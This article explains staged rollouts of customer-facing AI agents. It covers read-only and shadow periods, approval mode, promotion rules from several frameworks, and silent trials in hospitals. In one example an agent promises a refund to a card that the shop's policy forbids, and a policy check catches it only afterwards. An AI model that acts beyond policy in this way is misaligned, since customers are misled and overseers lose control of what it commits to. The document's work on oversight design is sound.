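# Staged rollout of customer-facing AI agents: how read-only periods, minimum times and promotion rules are set

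## What it means to roll out a customer-facing agent in stages

A customer-facing agent is an AI system that deals with a company's customers and can use tools, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. It usually runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which takes in written instructions and the customer's message, then produces either a reply or a command to other software. Companies often introduce such an agent through a staged rollout, in which it at first only reads, then drafts replies for a human to approve, and then acts by itself within limits. Published schedules set numerical requirements for these stages, such as a minimum number of weeks, a share of drafts that staff must have accepted, or a number of consecutive cases without a correction.

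### From the customer's message to the refund

*$\tau^2$-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, or standard test, from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. A second language model plays the customer. At each turn the agent either sends a message or calls a tool. In the benchmark's simulated shop it has thirteen tools. Six only read data, such as a customer's profile or an order. The other seven write, meaning they change something, such as a pending order. The shop's policy requires the agent to identify the customer, look up the order, then list the details of the planned action and get a "yes" before it acts. The agent must hand some requests over to a human.

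*PersonaChatBench* (2026), another test with simulated customers, requires a similar order. If a case lists look-ups, such as verifying the customer's identity or validating the purchase, the agent must make them before it uses any tool that carries out a decision. A separate tool passes the case to a manager.

*LedgerAgent* (2026) includes a refund conversation from the simulated shop. The customer wants to return a tablet and have the money go to a credit card. The agent finds the account by name and postcode, reads all four of the customer's orders, and identifies the item as a delivered gold tablet that cost $989.70 and was paid for with a gift card. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original means of payment or to a gift card already in the customer's profile, so the credit card is not allowed. The agent still writes that it will refund $989.70 to the customer's Mastercard,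 and the customer agrees. The system in the paper has a policy check between the agent and the database, which intercepts forbidden writes and returns the reason to the model. This check can keep the money from going to the wrong place, but it acts only after the agent has promised the refund to the customer in writing.

### Authority and exposure

A company can stage an agent's authority, which covers what the agent may do and what a human must approve, and its exposure, which is the share of customers or conversations it handles. Exposure might go from 1% to 10% to 100%.

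A defined amount of authority is a level. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), a set of rules from an industry body for cloud security, has four levels and names them after job titles, from Intern to Principal. Applied to a refund request in a shop, they come out roughly like this:

| Level | What the agent may do | What staff do | A refund request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only (Intern) | Read data, analyse it, report to staff | Everything the customer sees | The agent flags that the order qualifies; a human replies and pays |
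| Approval mode (Junior) | Draft replies and prepare actions | Approve each one before it takes effect | The agent prepares reply and refund; a human releases both |
| Acting within limits (Senior) | Carry out approved types of action, up to a cap | Receive notice afterwards | The agent pays small refunds itself |
| Acting alone (Principal) | Run its whole domain and pass on unusual cases | Set the strategy and audit | The agent settles ordinary refunds and escalates the odd ones |

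Each level in the table combines two choices that could be made separately. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026, updated in May), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, distinguishes between an agent's action-space and its autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent is permitted to do, which depends mainly on its tools and whether they read or write. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides when and how to act, which depends on its instructions and how closely humans are involved. A shop could give its agent the refund tool and still require a person to approve every refund.

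An agent's authority can grow while its exposure to customers stays the same. *Deploy Email AI Agent in shadow mode* explains that administrators of Freshdesk, a program for handling customer email, choose the AI agent's audience separately from whether its replies go out or stay internal. They can therefore switch the replies on without adding customers to the audience. Exposure can also grow on its own schedule. Salesforce let its support agent talk to customers from the first week of a four-week rollout, but only to 10% of signed-in users, which came to fewer than 150 conversations.

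The Agentic Trust Framework sets minimum times of two, four and eight weeks. At full exposure, a hypothetical shop's agent that handles 200 conversations a day would handle 2,800 in two weeks, 5,600 in four and 11,200 in eight. In two weeks at 10% exposure it would handle 280, and at 1% it would handle 28.

Exposure mostly determines how many customers a fault reaches, and authority how bad a single fault can be. If the agent drafts replies for all 200 daily conversations and staff check every draft, exposure is complete but no customer receives an unchecked reply. If the agent can pay refunds of any size in 1% of conversations, it deals with only two customers a day but could lose the shop a lot of money on either of them. Low exposure also slows learning, since at two conversations a day the shop sees only 28 in two weeks.

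An agent can be at different levels for different types of request, so a statement that "the agent" has reached some level doesn't specify which requests that level covers. In *Customer support chatbot*, a worked example from Langfuse, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, the bot may start answering customers directly for the types of request where staff rarely had to change its drafts, while the rest still go through the support team. The shop's agent might therefore answer questions about delivery times without approval but remain in approval mode for refunds.

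### Why a read-only agent is not yet facing customers

At the Cloud Security Alliance's lowest level, a read-only agent may not create, update or delete records, send communications or trigger workflows. The ban covers communications because sending a message is an action on the outside world, just as changing an order is. If the shop removed all seven write tools in the benchmark, left the six that read, and let the agent chat with customers, the agent could not pay a refund, but it could still promise one. During a read-only period, then, the agent works on customers' data and shows the results to staff, without any contact with customers.

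Shadow mode is a form of read-only operation in which the agent writes the reply it would have sent. In Freshdesk's version, a customer's email goes to a human as usual, and the agent adds its own draft to the ticket as a private note. If the agent would have handed the customer over to a colleague, the handover message also becomes a private note. Plain, a competing product, has a "test mode" that records the reply in the conversation's timeline. In both products, staff can compare the agent's reply with the human's, which they cannot do if a read-only agent only summarises tickets or flags urgent ones.

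In approval mode, the agent's reply reaches the customer after a human approves it. Shadow mode can become approval mode in practice. Freshdesk, for example, puts a button under each shadow draft that copies it into the reply editor, where a human can edit and send it. Someone who does that is approving the agent's reply rather than comparing it with their own. To compare the agent's replies with ones written independently, a company would have to ask its staff to write their answers before opening the drafts, or hide each draft until they have sent their own reply.

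Before all of this, the company tests the agent without live customers, running it on old tickets, as in the first phase of Langfuse's example, or on simulated customers. In the original version of Sierra's benchmark, as *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains, the agent passes a simulated case if the database ends up exactly as it should and its replies contain the information the task calls for. The 115 retail and 50 airline tasks can be repeated at will, which is impossible in a live period. But *Lost in Simulation* concludes that users simulated by language models are unreliable proxies for human ones, and Barres and colleagues themselves put the error rate of the simulated customer in the original retail test at 40%, with critical errors at 12%. A read-only period uses real requests, in the proportions in which they arrive.

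An A/B test randomly assigns customers to one of two versions, such as the agent or the human team, and compares how often they return with the same question or ask for a refund. The agent must be live for at least some customers. A release to 10% of customers can double as an A/B test if the 10% are chosen at random. If the company chooses them by rule (signed-in users only, or one mailbox), the two groups may differ from the start, and a difference in outcomes is much weaker evidence of the agent's effect.

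### Which mistakes a shop can take back

Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days and its agent gets this wrong, believing the limit to be 60.

If the agent mistakenly writes "60 days" in an internal note, a colleague who spots the error can correct it without further consequences, provided nobody has already relied on the note.

If the agent pays a refund by mistake on day 45, the money has left the shop. Staff can ask for it back, which may work but will probably annoy the customer. At least the loss has a known size and appears in the accounts, and a cap on refunds would have limited it in advance.

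If the agent tells a customer on day 10 that she has 60 days to return a parcel, she may put it aside until day 45. A correction on day 46 comes after the actual return window has closed. The shop must then either accept a return its policy does not allow or go back on what the agent told her. The agent used no write tool, so a cap on refunds never applied and the order database shows nothing unusual.

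Promises are also harder to detect automatically. Langfuse uses a second language model to look for replies that promise a refund or a discount, reasoning that a keyword filter would miss most phrasings. The check flags replies after customers have received them, so the team learns which customers to contact but can't stop the replies from going out.

IMDA lists sending communications as an example of an irreversible action, alongside making payments and permanently deleting data, and recommends human approval before such actions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives sending an email to a customer as its own example. Its study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of actions in a sample of nearly a million tool calls appeared irreversible, as classified by a Claude model. But close to half of the sample came from software engineering, where most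 changes are easy to undo, and customer service made up at most a few percent. The share must be far higher for an agent whose work consists of writing to customers.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, part of the design guidance from Amazon's cloud business, sorts an agent's actions into three tiers. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone, takes medium-risk ones while keeping an operator informed, and needs explicit approval for anything high-risk or irreversible. Taken literally, the last tier would include every message to a customer, since a sent message can't be taken back, and the shop's agent could never leave approval mode. A company that lets it leave has decided that some irreversible actions, such as telling a customer the wrong delivery day, are minor enough to risk. To set an agent's level, a company therefore has to estimate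 how much harm a mistake would do as well as whether it could be reversed.

### Autonomy as a design decision

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It treats autonomy as a choice the developer makes, separate from the agent's capability and its surroundings. A developer can therefore require a highly capable agent to ask before every step, or let a fairly weak one run unattended on a simple, well-bounded task. Anthropic's coding agent, for example, can read files freely by default but must ask before it modifies anything, and users can lift that requirement for routine tasks.

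There is some evidence from practice that an agent's autonomy can change separately from its capability. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent worked before stopping. The threshold for the longest-running 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly across the release of new models, whereas capability alone should have produced jumps. Programmers supervising their own work are in a very different position from a shop serving strangers, so this supports the distinction but is little help in setting the right level of autonomy for a customer-facing agent.

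Feng and colleagues order their five levels by the role left to the user. An operator plans and directs, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives advice while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency stop.

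These roles do not correspond exactly to a shop's levels. A member of staff in approval mode signs off everything, which is much closer control than Feng and colleagues' "approver" has. More importantly, Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In a shop that is the customer, while the person who reviews drafts is someone else, with different information and interests. In the tablet case, the customer had approved the refund to the Mastercard, but nobody at the shop had.

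## The published schedules and the reasons given for them

The Agentic Trust Framework, whose four levels run from Intern to Principal, has one of the most detailed published schedules. Josh Woodruff, founder of MassiveScale.AI, developed it, and the Cloud Security Alliance published it in February 2026. It applies the security principle of "zero trust" to AI agents. Under this principle, no user or program gets access by default, and each has to keep proving that it should have access.

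### Two, four and eight weeks

An agent must spend at least two weeks at the read-only level. It then needs at least four weeks in approval mode, with staff accepting more than 95% of its recommendations. After that, it may act within limits and notify staff afterwards. It needs eight weeks of this without a critical incident before it may act alone. Reaching the top level therefore takes at least fourteen weeks.

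These minimum times are part of the first of five "gates", all of which an agent must pass before each promotion:

- Performance: besides the minimum time, the agent needs an accuracy above 95% before it may act within limits and above 99% before it may act alone. There is no accuracy requirement for leaving the read-only level. The agent must also have been available more than 99%, 99.5% and 99.9% of the time for the three promotions in turn.
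- Security: the company carries out a vulnerability assessment and a configuration audit every time. It adds a penetration test, in which testers try to break in, from the second promotion, and tests with deliberately hostile inputs at the third.
- Business value: the team defines what success means, measures a baseline and gets stakeholders to sign off. From the second promotion it also calculates the return on investment.
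- Incident record: the agent has had no critical incident at its current level. From the second promotion, the team must also have completed its root cause analysis of any problems and verified the fixes.
- Governance sign-off: the technical owner and the business owner approve every promotion. The security team joins them for the second and third, and a risk committee for the third.

In the shop with 200 conversations a day, staff could correct just under 280 of the agent's 5,600 drafts in approval mode without blocking the promotion. In the following eight weeks, the agent could get almost 112 of 11,200 conversations wrong, as long as none led to a critical incident. The Alliance's article doesn't define a critical incident, so the shop would have to decide whether telling a customer the wrong return window counts as one.

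A shop with one conversation a day would have only 28 drafts after four weeks. If one needed correction, the acceptance rate would be 96.4%, high enough for promotion, although 28 drafts are far weaker evidence than 5,600.

The article also treats acceptance rate and accuracy as the same measure. Its 95% figure is an acceptance rate in the description of approval mode but "accuracy" in the performance gate. The two can differ, because staff can accept a wrong draft they didn't read closely or change a correct one because they dislike its wording. The difference matters more for the 99% bar, because once the agent acts without approval, nobody accepts or rejects each action, so someone has to review finished cases and decide which were right. The article doesn't specify who does this or how many cases they check.

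### Where the weeks come from

Woodruff compares agents with employees, who also get more responsibility as they show that they can handle it. This comparison supports having levels, but it doesn't explain why the first should take two weeks rather than one or six. The levels match an earlier AWS classification, which the Cloud Security Alliance credits. The Framework added the minimum times, among other things.

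The article doesn't show how the periods of two, four and eight weeks were derived, though the full specification it refers readers to, on the code-sharing site GitHub, may do so. Each period is twice as long as the one before, which looks more like a rule of thumb than a calculation.

The schedule may follow the time a company needs to build its controls. Woodruff's targets are two to three weeks for a basic system, four to six for one that can support an agent acting within limits, and eight to twelve for one that can support an agent acting alone. An agent on the fastest schedule becomes eligible for its three promotions in weeks 2, 6 and 14. If the company starts building when the agent's read-only period begins, the controls for each new level would be ready at about the time the agent becomes eligible for it. Woodruff doesn't make this connection, but if this is the reason, the waiting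 times depend more on the company's readiness than on the agent's reliability.

Another possible explanation comes from *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* (2026), an article by RuleMesh, which sells regulatory compliance data. It reports that the Framework requires at least seven days or 1,000 operations to establish an agent's normal behaviour. Two weeks would then leave a second week to notice departures from that behaviour. RuleMesh doesn't connect the two rules either, and its account of the schedule is not fully reliable. At one point it places the eight weeks before the level at which the agent acts within limits, but the agent spends them at that level.

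### The healthcare team

The Alliance's article describes one unnamed healthcare IT operations team that followed the schedule. After an automated workflow with too many permissions nearly caused an incident, the team introduced an internal agent in stages. For two weeks the agent read operational data, wrote summaries and flagged possible problems, while staff reviewed everything it produced. For the next four weeks it could also propose fixes, each requiring human approval. During those four weeks the team measured the quality of the proposals, the effort of reviewing them and the rate of incidents.

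According to the article, staff were approving more than 95% of the recommendations unchanged by "the end of the first month". It isn't clear when that month began, but if it began with the read-only period, the figure covers only about two weeks of recommendations.

The account doesn't say how many recommendations the agent made, so the 95% could refer to 20 cases or 2,000. It also omits what was wrong with the rejected ones, how carefully staff reviewed the rest, and what the team found when it measured review effort and incidents. Woodruff credits the approach with faster operations but gives no figure. The story ends before the agent acts without approval, so it contains no evidence on the eight-week period. Because the team used the recommended times, its experience doesn't show whether one week or ten would have worked as well.

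The agent also did not deal with customers. An IT specialist who receives a bad proposal about a server can recognise it as bad, but the shop's customer is unlikely to know that the agent has the return window wrong. The case is therefore very weak evidence for a customer-facing schedule, and mainly shows that a team can carry out the first two stages.

### The Framework since February

*Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions* (Woodruff, April 2026) reports that two organisations independently built software based on the Framework within 30 days of its publication. One, a team at Microsoft, built software that checks agents' actions against fixed rules. In a test with 11 agents, it made more than 7,000 such decisions over 11 days. The team also proposed several additions to the specification, including a method for quantifying trust scores. Woodruff argues that the quick uptake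 shows the Framework meets a real need. The uptake suggests that engineers can turn the rules into working software, but it is not evidence about the waiting times, since even the shortest is longer than the whole test.

Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane*, a press release from the end of that month, announced an agreement to transfer stewardship of the Framework to the CSAI Foundation, a non-profit the Alliance launched for AI security and safety. Woodruff continues to lead the Framework's development. The release describes the transfer as an acquisition, though Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (2026) noted that no financial terms were disclosed. In June the Alliance released *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) for open peer review. That paper makes the Framework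 part of a larger governance scheme and keeps its four levels. The Framework has more institutional backing than it had in February, but these announcements add no evidence for its numbers.

### Schedules that count cases

Under the Framework, a shop with one conversation a day waits as long as a shop with 200. Other schedules count what the agent has done, so a busy agent can be promoted faster.

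AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a system that gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 100, based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score. Safety, consistency (no drift in how the agent uses its tools) and compliance (reasoning before acting and keeping to its guardrails) make up 20% each. Efficiency, meaning few retries and little wasted effort, makes up the remaining 15%.

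The score places the agent in one of four tiers. Up to 40, it can only read and list data. From 41, it can also write, with a human approving high-risk actions. From 71, it can execute and modify, and staff look at anomalies. From 91, it has full access, and staff audit its work afterwards. Every new agent starts in the lowest tier, however well it did in tests. To enter a higher tier, it needs a score five points above that tier's minimum (46, 76 or 96) throughout the window of 50 actions.

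AWS says that without the five points, an agent whose score hovered around a boundary would keep moving up and down. It doesn't explain why the window has 50 actions or why accuracy counts for 25%, and it offers the weights and tier boundaries as a "starting template" for companies to adapt.

An agent can complete 50 actions very quickly. If each tool call counts as an action, the tablet refund described earlier took at least five, because the agent looked up the customer's account and read four orders. At 200 such conversations a day, the shop's agent would make 1,000 calls, and it would reach 50 in a little over an hour if customers wrote around the clock. Even if it needed one 50-action window to earn the score and another to hold it, it could qualify for its first promotion within an afternoon.

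The weights also let a good result on one measure make up for a poor one on another. An agent with full marks on everything else could reach the top tier with an accuracy score of 85, because a quarter of 85 plus the other 75 points comes to just over 96. Under the Framework, an agent needs at least 99% accuracy to act alone. AWS protects only safety from this averaging, by setting a separate minimum whose value it doesn't state. Staff rejections also limit the safety score. If staff reject 30% of an agent's proposals, its safety score can't exceed 70.

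In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) measure an agent's progress separately for each skill. At first the agent only observes. It then writes drafts in isolation, and a supervisor reviews all of them. At the next tier, its drafts are meant for use, but a human must approve each one first. At the last tier, the agent carries out the skill independently under continuous monitoring. A human authorises the move from observing to drafting after a set number of sessions. Later promotions depend on how often reviewers have to correct the agent's work.

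Weber and Taneja, who work at a company called Pheo, divide the agent's outputs for a skill into successive windows $W_1, W_2, \ldots$, each with the same number of outputs, $N$. If $c(x)$ is 1 when a human had to correct output $x$ and 0 when nobody did, the correction rate of a window is

$$\rho(W)=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{x\in W}c(x)$$

For a promotion after window $t$, two conditions must hold:

$$\rho(W_t)<\rho(W_{t-3}) \quad\text{and}\quad \rho(W_t)\le\tau_{\text{corr}}$$

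The correction rate must be lower than it was three windows earlier and must not exceed a limit, $\tau_{\text{corr}}$. If the company has a validated way of scoring quality, a minimum proportion of outputs must also reach a minimum score. Finally, a human must authorise the promotion.

Suppose the shop chooses windows of 50 refund drafts and a limit of 5%. Reviewers correct six drafts in the first window, then five, four and two. The correction rate falls from 12% to 4%, so the agent meets both conditions after 200 drafts. An agent that needs no corrections from the start can never meet the first condition as written, because its rate can't fall below zero.

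Weber and Taneja look back three windows because this allows for normal variation while still detecting real improvement. They don't set the window size or the limit, which are the numbers that matter most, so a company has to choose them. Their pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts in each part and a language model as judge, tested ways of improving output quality. It didn't put an agent through a promotion, so there is no evidence yet on how well the rule selects agents.

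Newlin (2026), in *When to Let Your AI Employee Act Without Review*, proposes a much simpler rule on the blog of Viktor, a vendor whose agent works inside Slack. An internal task may run without prior approval after ten consecutive runs in which nobody had to correct anything material, such as a figure, a recipient or the substance of the wording. Formatting changes don't break the streak. Work that people outside the company will see needs twenty such runs. A human still reviews one in five outputs from tasks that qualify, at irregular intervals. Reviews drop to once a month only for low-stakes internal tasks with a long clean record.

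Newlin calls ten a "sensible default" but gives no calculation for it. He says the purpose of counting is to replace a manager's gut feeling with something that can be checked. He asks more of external work because a wrong number in a team channel causes mild embarrassment, while one in a client's report damages trust.

His main example is a weekly post of business figures, so ten runs take about ten weeks. During that time the data and the people using it may change, and staff have many chances to notice a mistake. The shop's agent could complete ten conversations in little more than an hour, and they might all be about the same delayed delivery.

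*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) requires an agent to have at least 20 sessions, sufficient scores on five measures, no declining trend and no strongly negative event in the last 30 days before the system can recommend giving it more authority. A human must then approve the change. The system marks scores based on fewer than 20 sessions as low-confidence. An agent that started yesterday can meet the 30-day condition, so that condition doesn't set a minimum time.

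The table shows what each schedule would mean for the example shop, counting each conversation as one run or session.

| Schedule | What it counts | Main condition for more authority | Fastest case in the shop | Reason given for the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Trust Framework (Cloud Security Alliance) | Weeks and percentages | 2 weeks read-only; 4 weeks with over 95% accepted; 8 weeks with no critical incident | 6 weeks until it acts within limits, 14 until it acts alone | None for the weeks in the article |
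| Graduated autonomy (AWS) | Last 50 actions | Score of 46, 76 or 96, depending on the tier | Hours per promotion | Only for the five-point margin |
| Digital Apprentice (Weber and Taneja) | Corrections per window, for each skill | Fewer than three windows earlier, and no more than a set limit | Four windows, whose size the shop chooses | Only for looking back three windows |
| Viktor (Newlin) | Consecutive runs without a correction, for each task | 10 runs for internal tasks, 20 for external ones | An hour or two for internal tasks; never for customer emails or payments | "Sensible default" |
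| Progressive Trust (Sato) | Sessions and recent negative events | 20 sessions and none in 30 days | A few hours | Scores from fewer than 20 sessions count as low-confidence |

The schedules differ so much partly because their authors had different work in mind. Even so, the difference between six weeks and an afternoon would be hard to explain if both came from measurements of how quickly agents become reliable. Most of the authors also have something to sell. AWS builds its pattern from its own paid services, Newlin writes for a vendor of agents, and Woodruff's company offers training and help implementing the Framework.

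### Refunds and customer emails

The Framework lists automated customer refunds, within limits, as one use for a third-level agent, so the shop's agent could start paying small refunds without approval after six weeks. Newlin would not allow this, because he keeps payments and customer emails under review permanently, however long the agent's streak.

This leaves very little that his threshold of twenty runs could apply to. He also counts published content and mass updates to important records as irreversible, and in one place he recommends permanent review for anything external *or* irreversible. Read strictly, that covers all external work, and no streak of runs would ever end the review. On a looser reading, twenty runs might be enough to end review for something like a document that a client can open and the company can still correct.

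Newlin argues that a clean record shows how often an agent makes mistakes but doesn't make a sent email easier to take back. He adds that most companies likewise read junior employees' emails to clients before they go out. The comparison is imperfect, because junior employees don't stay junior and most managers eventually stop reading their emails. Woodruff uses the same comparison to argue for the opposite policy, in which an agent with a good record eventually earns independence.

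The argument for letting the agent pay refunds is that the damage from its mistakes can be limited, even if not every mistake can be prevented. The Framework requires a cap on each transaction and limits on the cumulative impact, and staff are notified of what the agent did so they can step in quickly.

A cap doesn't cover promises made in emails, and the Framework is less explicit about emails. It lists drafting customer service replies under approval mode, and none of its examples for the third level involves writing freely to customers. But an agent at that level may carry out any type of action the company has approved, which could include sending replies. The two positions therefore clearly conflict over refunds, but they conflict over emails only if a company lets third-level agents send replies.

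Newlin's rule suits an office assistant that occasionally writes to a client. For a support agent, it would require a human to approve every reply for as long as the agent is in use. At one minute per draft, the shop would spend more than three hours a day reviewing 200 drafts, and Newlin warns that people who review everything end up approving without looking. The strictness of his rule is notable because Viktor's vendor would presumably benefit if customers relied on its agent more, although a strict rule also protects the vendor from blame when an email goes wrong.

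For the shop, a reasonable reading of the two arguments is that small refunds can come out of approval mode before free-form replies do.

### Official guidance

Governments and standards bodies could in principle provide the numbers that these authors chose for themselves. Singapore's framework for agentic AI recommends human approval before irreversible actions, but Weber and Taneja describe it as "high-level" on when to relax that approval. They compare it with classifications that define levels of autonomy without specifying how an agent moves between them. Weber and Taneja have a stake in this assessment because they present their own promotion rule as filling the gap.

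Sato goes further and claims that nothing equivalent to his scheme exists at the IETF (which sets technical standards for the internet), the international standards organisation ISO or its American counterpart, NIST. He too is promoting his own proposal, and a standards body could recommend a waiting period without a complete scoring system like his. His document is not official guidance either, because it is an individual draft that the IETF hosts but has not endorsed.

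The Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges that the EU's AI Act doesn't explicitly address AI agents. The Alliance's article on the Framework links individual controls, such as logging the agent's actions and restricting its access, to provisions of the Act and to ISO and NIST security standards. It doesn't link the minimum times or the acceptance rate to any of them, so a company that follows the Framework's schedule can't cite these rules as the source of its minimums of two, four and eight weeks.

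## What a read-only period can and cannot show

After two weeks of read-only operation, the shop with 200 conversations a day has a log of about 2,800 real requests that its agent worked on. The log is useful for finding some kinds of fault but nearly useless for others, mainly because nothing the agent wrote affected the customer.

### From the live message to the baseline

In shadow mode, the agent works from a copy of the customer's message. It looks up the order and the relevant help articles in the shop's live systems, then drafts a reply. The shop stores the draft, the agent's look-ups, any tool call it attempted, and the version of its model and instructions. After a staff member answers the customer, a reviewer compares the two replies.

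Hospitals call a read-only period silent deployment. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, define it as running a tool on current cases and logging its output without showing it to anyone who makes decisions. They suggest comparing drafted text with a reference answer, scoring it against a written rubric, or checking whether it leaves out something important. For draft replies to patients, reviewers would look for factual errors, omissions and unsupported statements. A shop can most easily use its staff's replies as reference answers, though those replies are sometimes wrong.

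The reviewer then sorts the disagreements by cause, because each cause needs a different fix. If the agent had no article on gift wrapping, someone has to write one. If it took "I never got it" to mean a parcel when the customer meant a refund, the developers may have to change its instructions. If fixes don't help, Poursoltan and colleagues list narrowing the tool's task or postponing its introduction as options.

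The same log gives the shop a baseline, a statistical description of which tools the agent normally uses, how long it takes and how often it would hand a customer over. The Cloud Security Alliance requires a baseline so that software can later detect departures from it. In AWS's system, a filter compares each new tool call with the agent's past mix of calls. *Anomaly Detection Baseline*, part of an online guide for developers, gives the example of a claims-processing agent that takes 8.2 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 seconds. The alarm goes off above 11 seconds, about 2.5 standard deviations over the average. When the average climbs to 12.3 seconds over three days, the team finds that one tool now takes more than four seconds per call instead of half a second.

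A baseline describes what the agent usually does, which may not be correct. If the agent has wrongly told customers since its first day that they have 60 days to return a parcel, repeating the error will not set off an alarm. The baseline also goes out of date at promotion because it contains only look-ups, so once the agent has the refund tool, every refund will differ from the baseline. The developers' guide recommends computing a new baseline whenever the agent's specification changes, and new permissions are surely such a change.

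### Faults that live requests bring out

A read-only period is good at exposing faults in the agent's knowledge and access. An outdated article is easy to spot because it produces the same disagreement again and again. Missing access rights show up when the agent can't open orders from customers without an account. Somebody can also detect excessive rights if they read the log of look-ups and notice the agent opening files it doesn't need.

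Some of these faults stay hidden in tests on old tickets. By the time a ticket is old, the order record may already contain the refund a colleague granted, so the agent can read off the right answer. Machine-learning researchers call this data leakage. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, describe a version of it from a children's hospital in Toronto. Nurses take a patient's vital signs at one time and may enter them into the system later. If developers test a model using the time of measurement, the model gets data it would not yet have in real use. The hospital uses silent trials as one safeguard, because during them the model runs on the same data and infrastructure as it will after launch.

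The log also shows how much work the agent would leave for people. If the agent would have handed over 60 of the shop's 200 daily conversations, the shop knows roughly how many staff it still needs.

### Silent trials in hospitals

Most published evidence on running a tool silently before use comes from medicine. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) report on a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. They measured it by its AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery than to one that didn't. The AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from training, but fell to 0.50, no better than chance, in a silent trial of 523 kidneys from August to December 2020. At the chosen threshold, the model classed every kidney in the trial as needing surgery.

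The team first suspected a difference in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the kidney problem on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the affected side raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNGs. After the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.84, and a retrained model reached 0.92 in a second silent trial. Because the doctors never saw the predictions, the fault didn't affect any patient's care. A shop could have a similar problem if its test tickets were plain text but its live emails arrive with signatures, attachments and quoted earlier messages.

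Other trials found smaller drops. McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026), in *From prediction to practice*, ran a model silently for 13 months at a Zurich hospital to predict which patients would miss an MRI appointment. Its AUROC was 0.61 on 5,882 appointments, down from 0.65 in testing. The team attributes part of the drop to changes in the appointments. The model relied heavily on whether staff had left the reason for an appointment blank, and they gradually did so less often.

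*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the system closest to a customer-facing agent. The system uses a language model in several steps to find side effects of cancer immunotherapy in doctors' notes. On old notes, its F1 score for detecting current side effects was 0.92. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both false alarms and missed cases. In a silent three-month trial in 2025, on 884 notes, the system scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The live scores also cover judgements about cause and certainty, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier score, though the team expected some decline as patients and documentation changed.

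*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) describes a six-month silent run at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital that covered 1,052 admissions. A hospital that reviews ten notes a day needs months to collect as many cases as a busy support team handles in a week. All four trials lasted far longer than two weeks, but three of them covered fewer cases than the shop would see in two weeks.

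El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development, including several silent trials. Good results on old data often did not hold up under new conditions, although at least one silently monitored model stayed stable. The studies came mostly from rich countries and leaned towards radiology. They also cite an earlier review that found no formal guidance on how to run a silent trial, so medicine has no standard duration for a shop to copy. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (2026) recommends much the same order as the shop's levels, with a silent period before a pilot under human approval, but makes the move between them depend on meeting success criteria.

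### When the agent and the human disagree

Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI models extracted quality measures from hospital records. When the models and the human reviewers disagreed, the reviewers were wrong in nearly half of the cases. If the shop found 280 disagreements in its 2,800 conversations and the same proportion held, about 140 of them would be staff errors. Counting all 280 as agent errors would roughly double the agent's error count.

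Sometimes there is no clear right answer to compare the system's output with. Gallifant and colleagues had 17 research staff label notes, partly without AI help, and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Without AI help, their agreement on the severity of side effects was between 0.22 and 0.51. During the silent run, the system's severity grades matched human review in 62% of notes. If those reviewers varied as much as the research staff did, it is hard to tell how many of the remaining 38% were the system's mistakes.

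Such cases are common in customer service. A member of staff may accept a return on day 33 because the customer has shopped there for years, while the agent correctly applies the 30-day limit. The shop then has to decide whether to add this unwritten habit to the policy or stop it, and neither choice corrects an error by the agent. It helps if the reviewer judges both replies against the policy without knowing which one the agent wrote.

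Agreement can also mislead. If the agent and a new colleague rely on the same outdated article, their replies will match and both will be wrong. A reviewer who reads only the disagreements will miss these errors, so the shop should also check a sample of the matches.

### The customer never answers the agent

Suppose a customer asks whether she can still return a lamp. The agent's draft says she has 60 days, but the staff member tells her 30, and she replies that she will post the lamp tomorrow. The agent's next draft draws on a conversation that now contains the correct limit, and it gets the limit right. If the agent had been live, she might have asked whether the 60 days also applied to sale items, and the agent might well have based its answer on its own mistake.

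In shadow mode, the human's reply replaces the agent's after every turn, so the agent never has to continue from something it got wrong. To see how much this can hide, take an agent that gets 3% of its replies wrong when its previous reply was right, but 90% wrong when its previous reply was wrong, because it tends to repeat itself. (These figures are invented.) If $e_t$ is the chance that its reply at turn $t$ is wrong in a live conversation, then

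$$e_1=0.03,\qquad e_{t+1}=0.03\,(1-e_t)+0.90\,e_t$$

The chance of an error is almost 12% by the fifth reply, but in shadow mode the shop would measure 3% at every turn, no matter how many weeks it waited.

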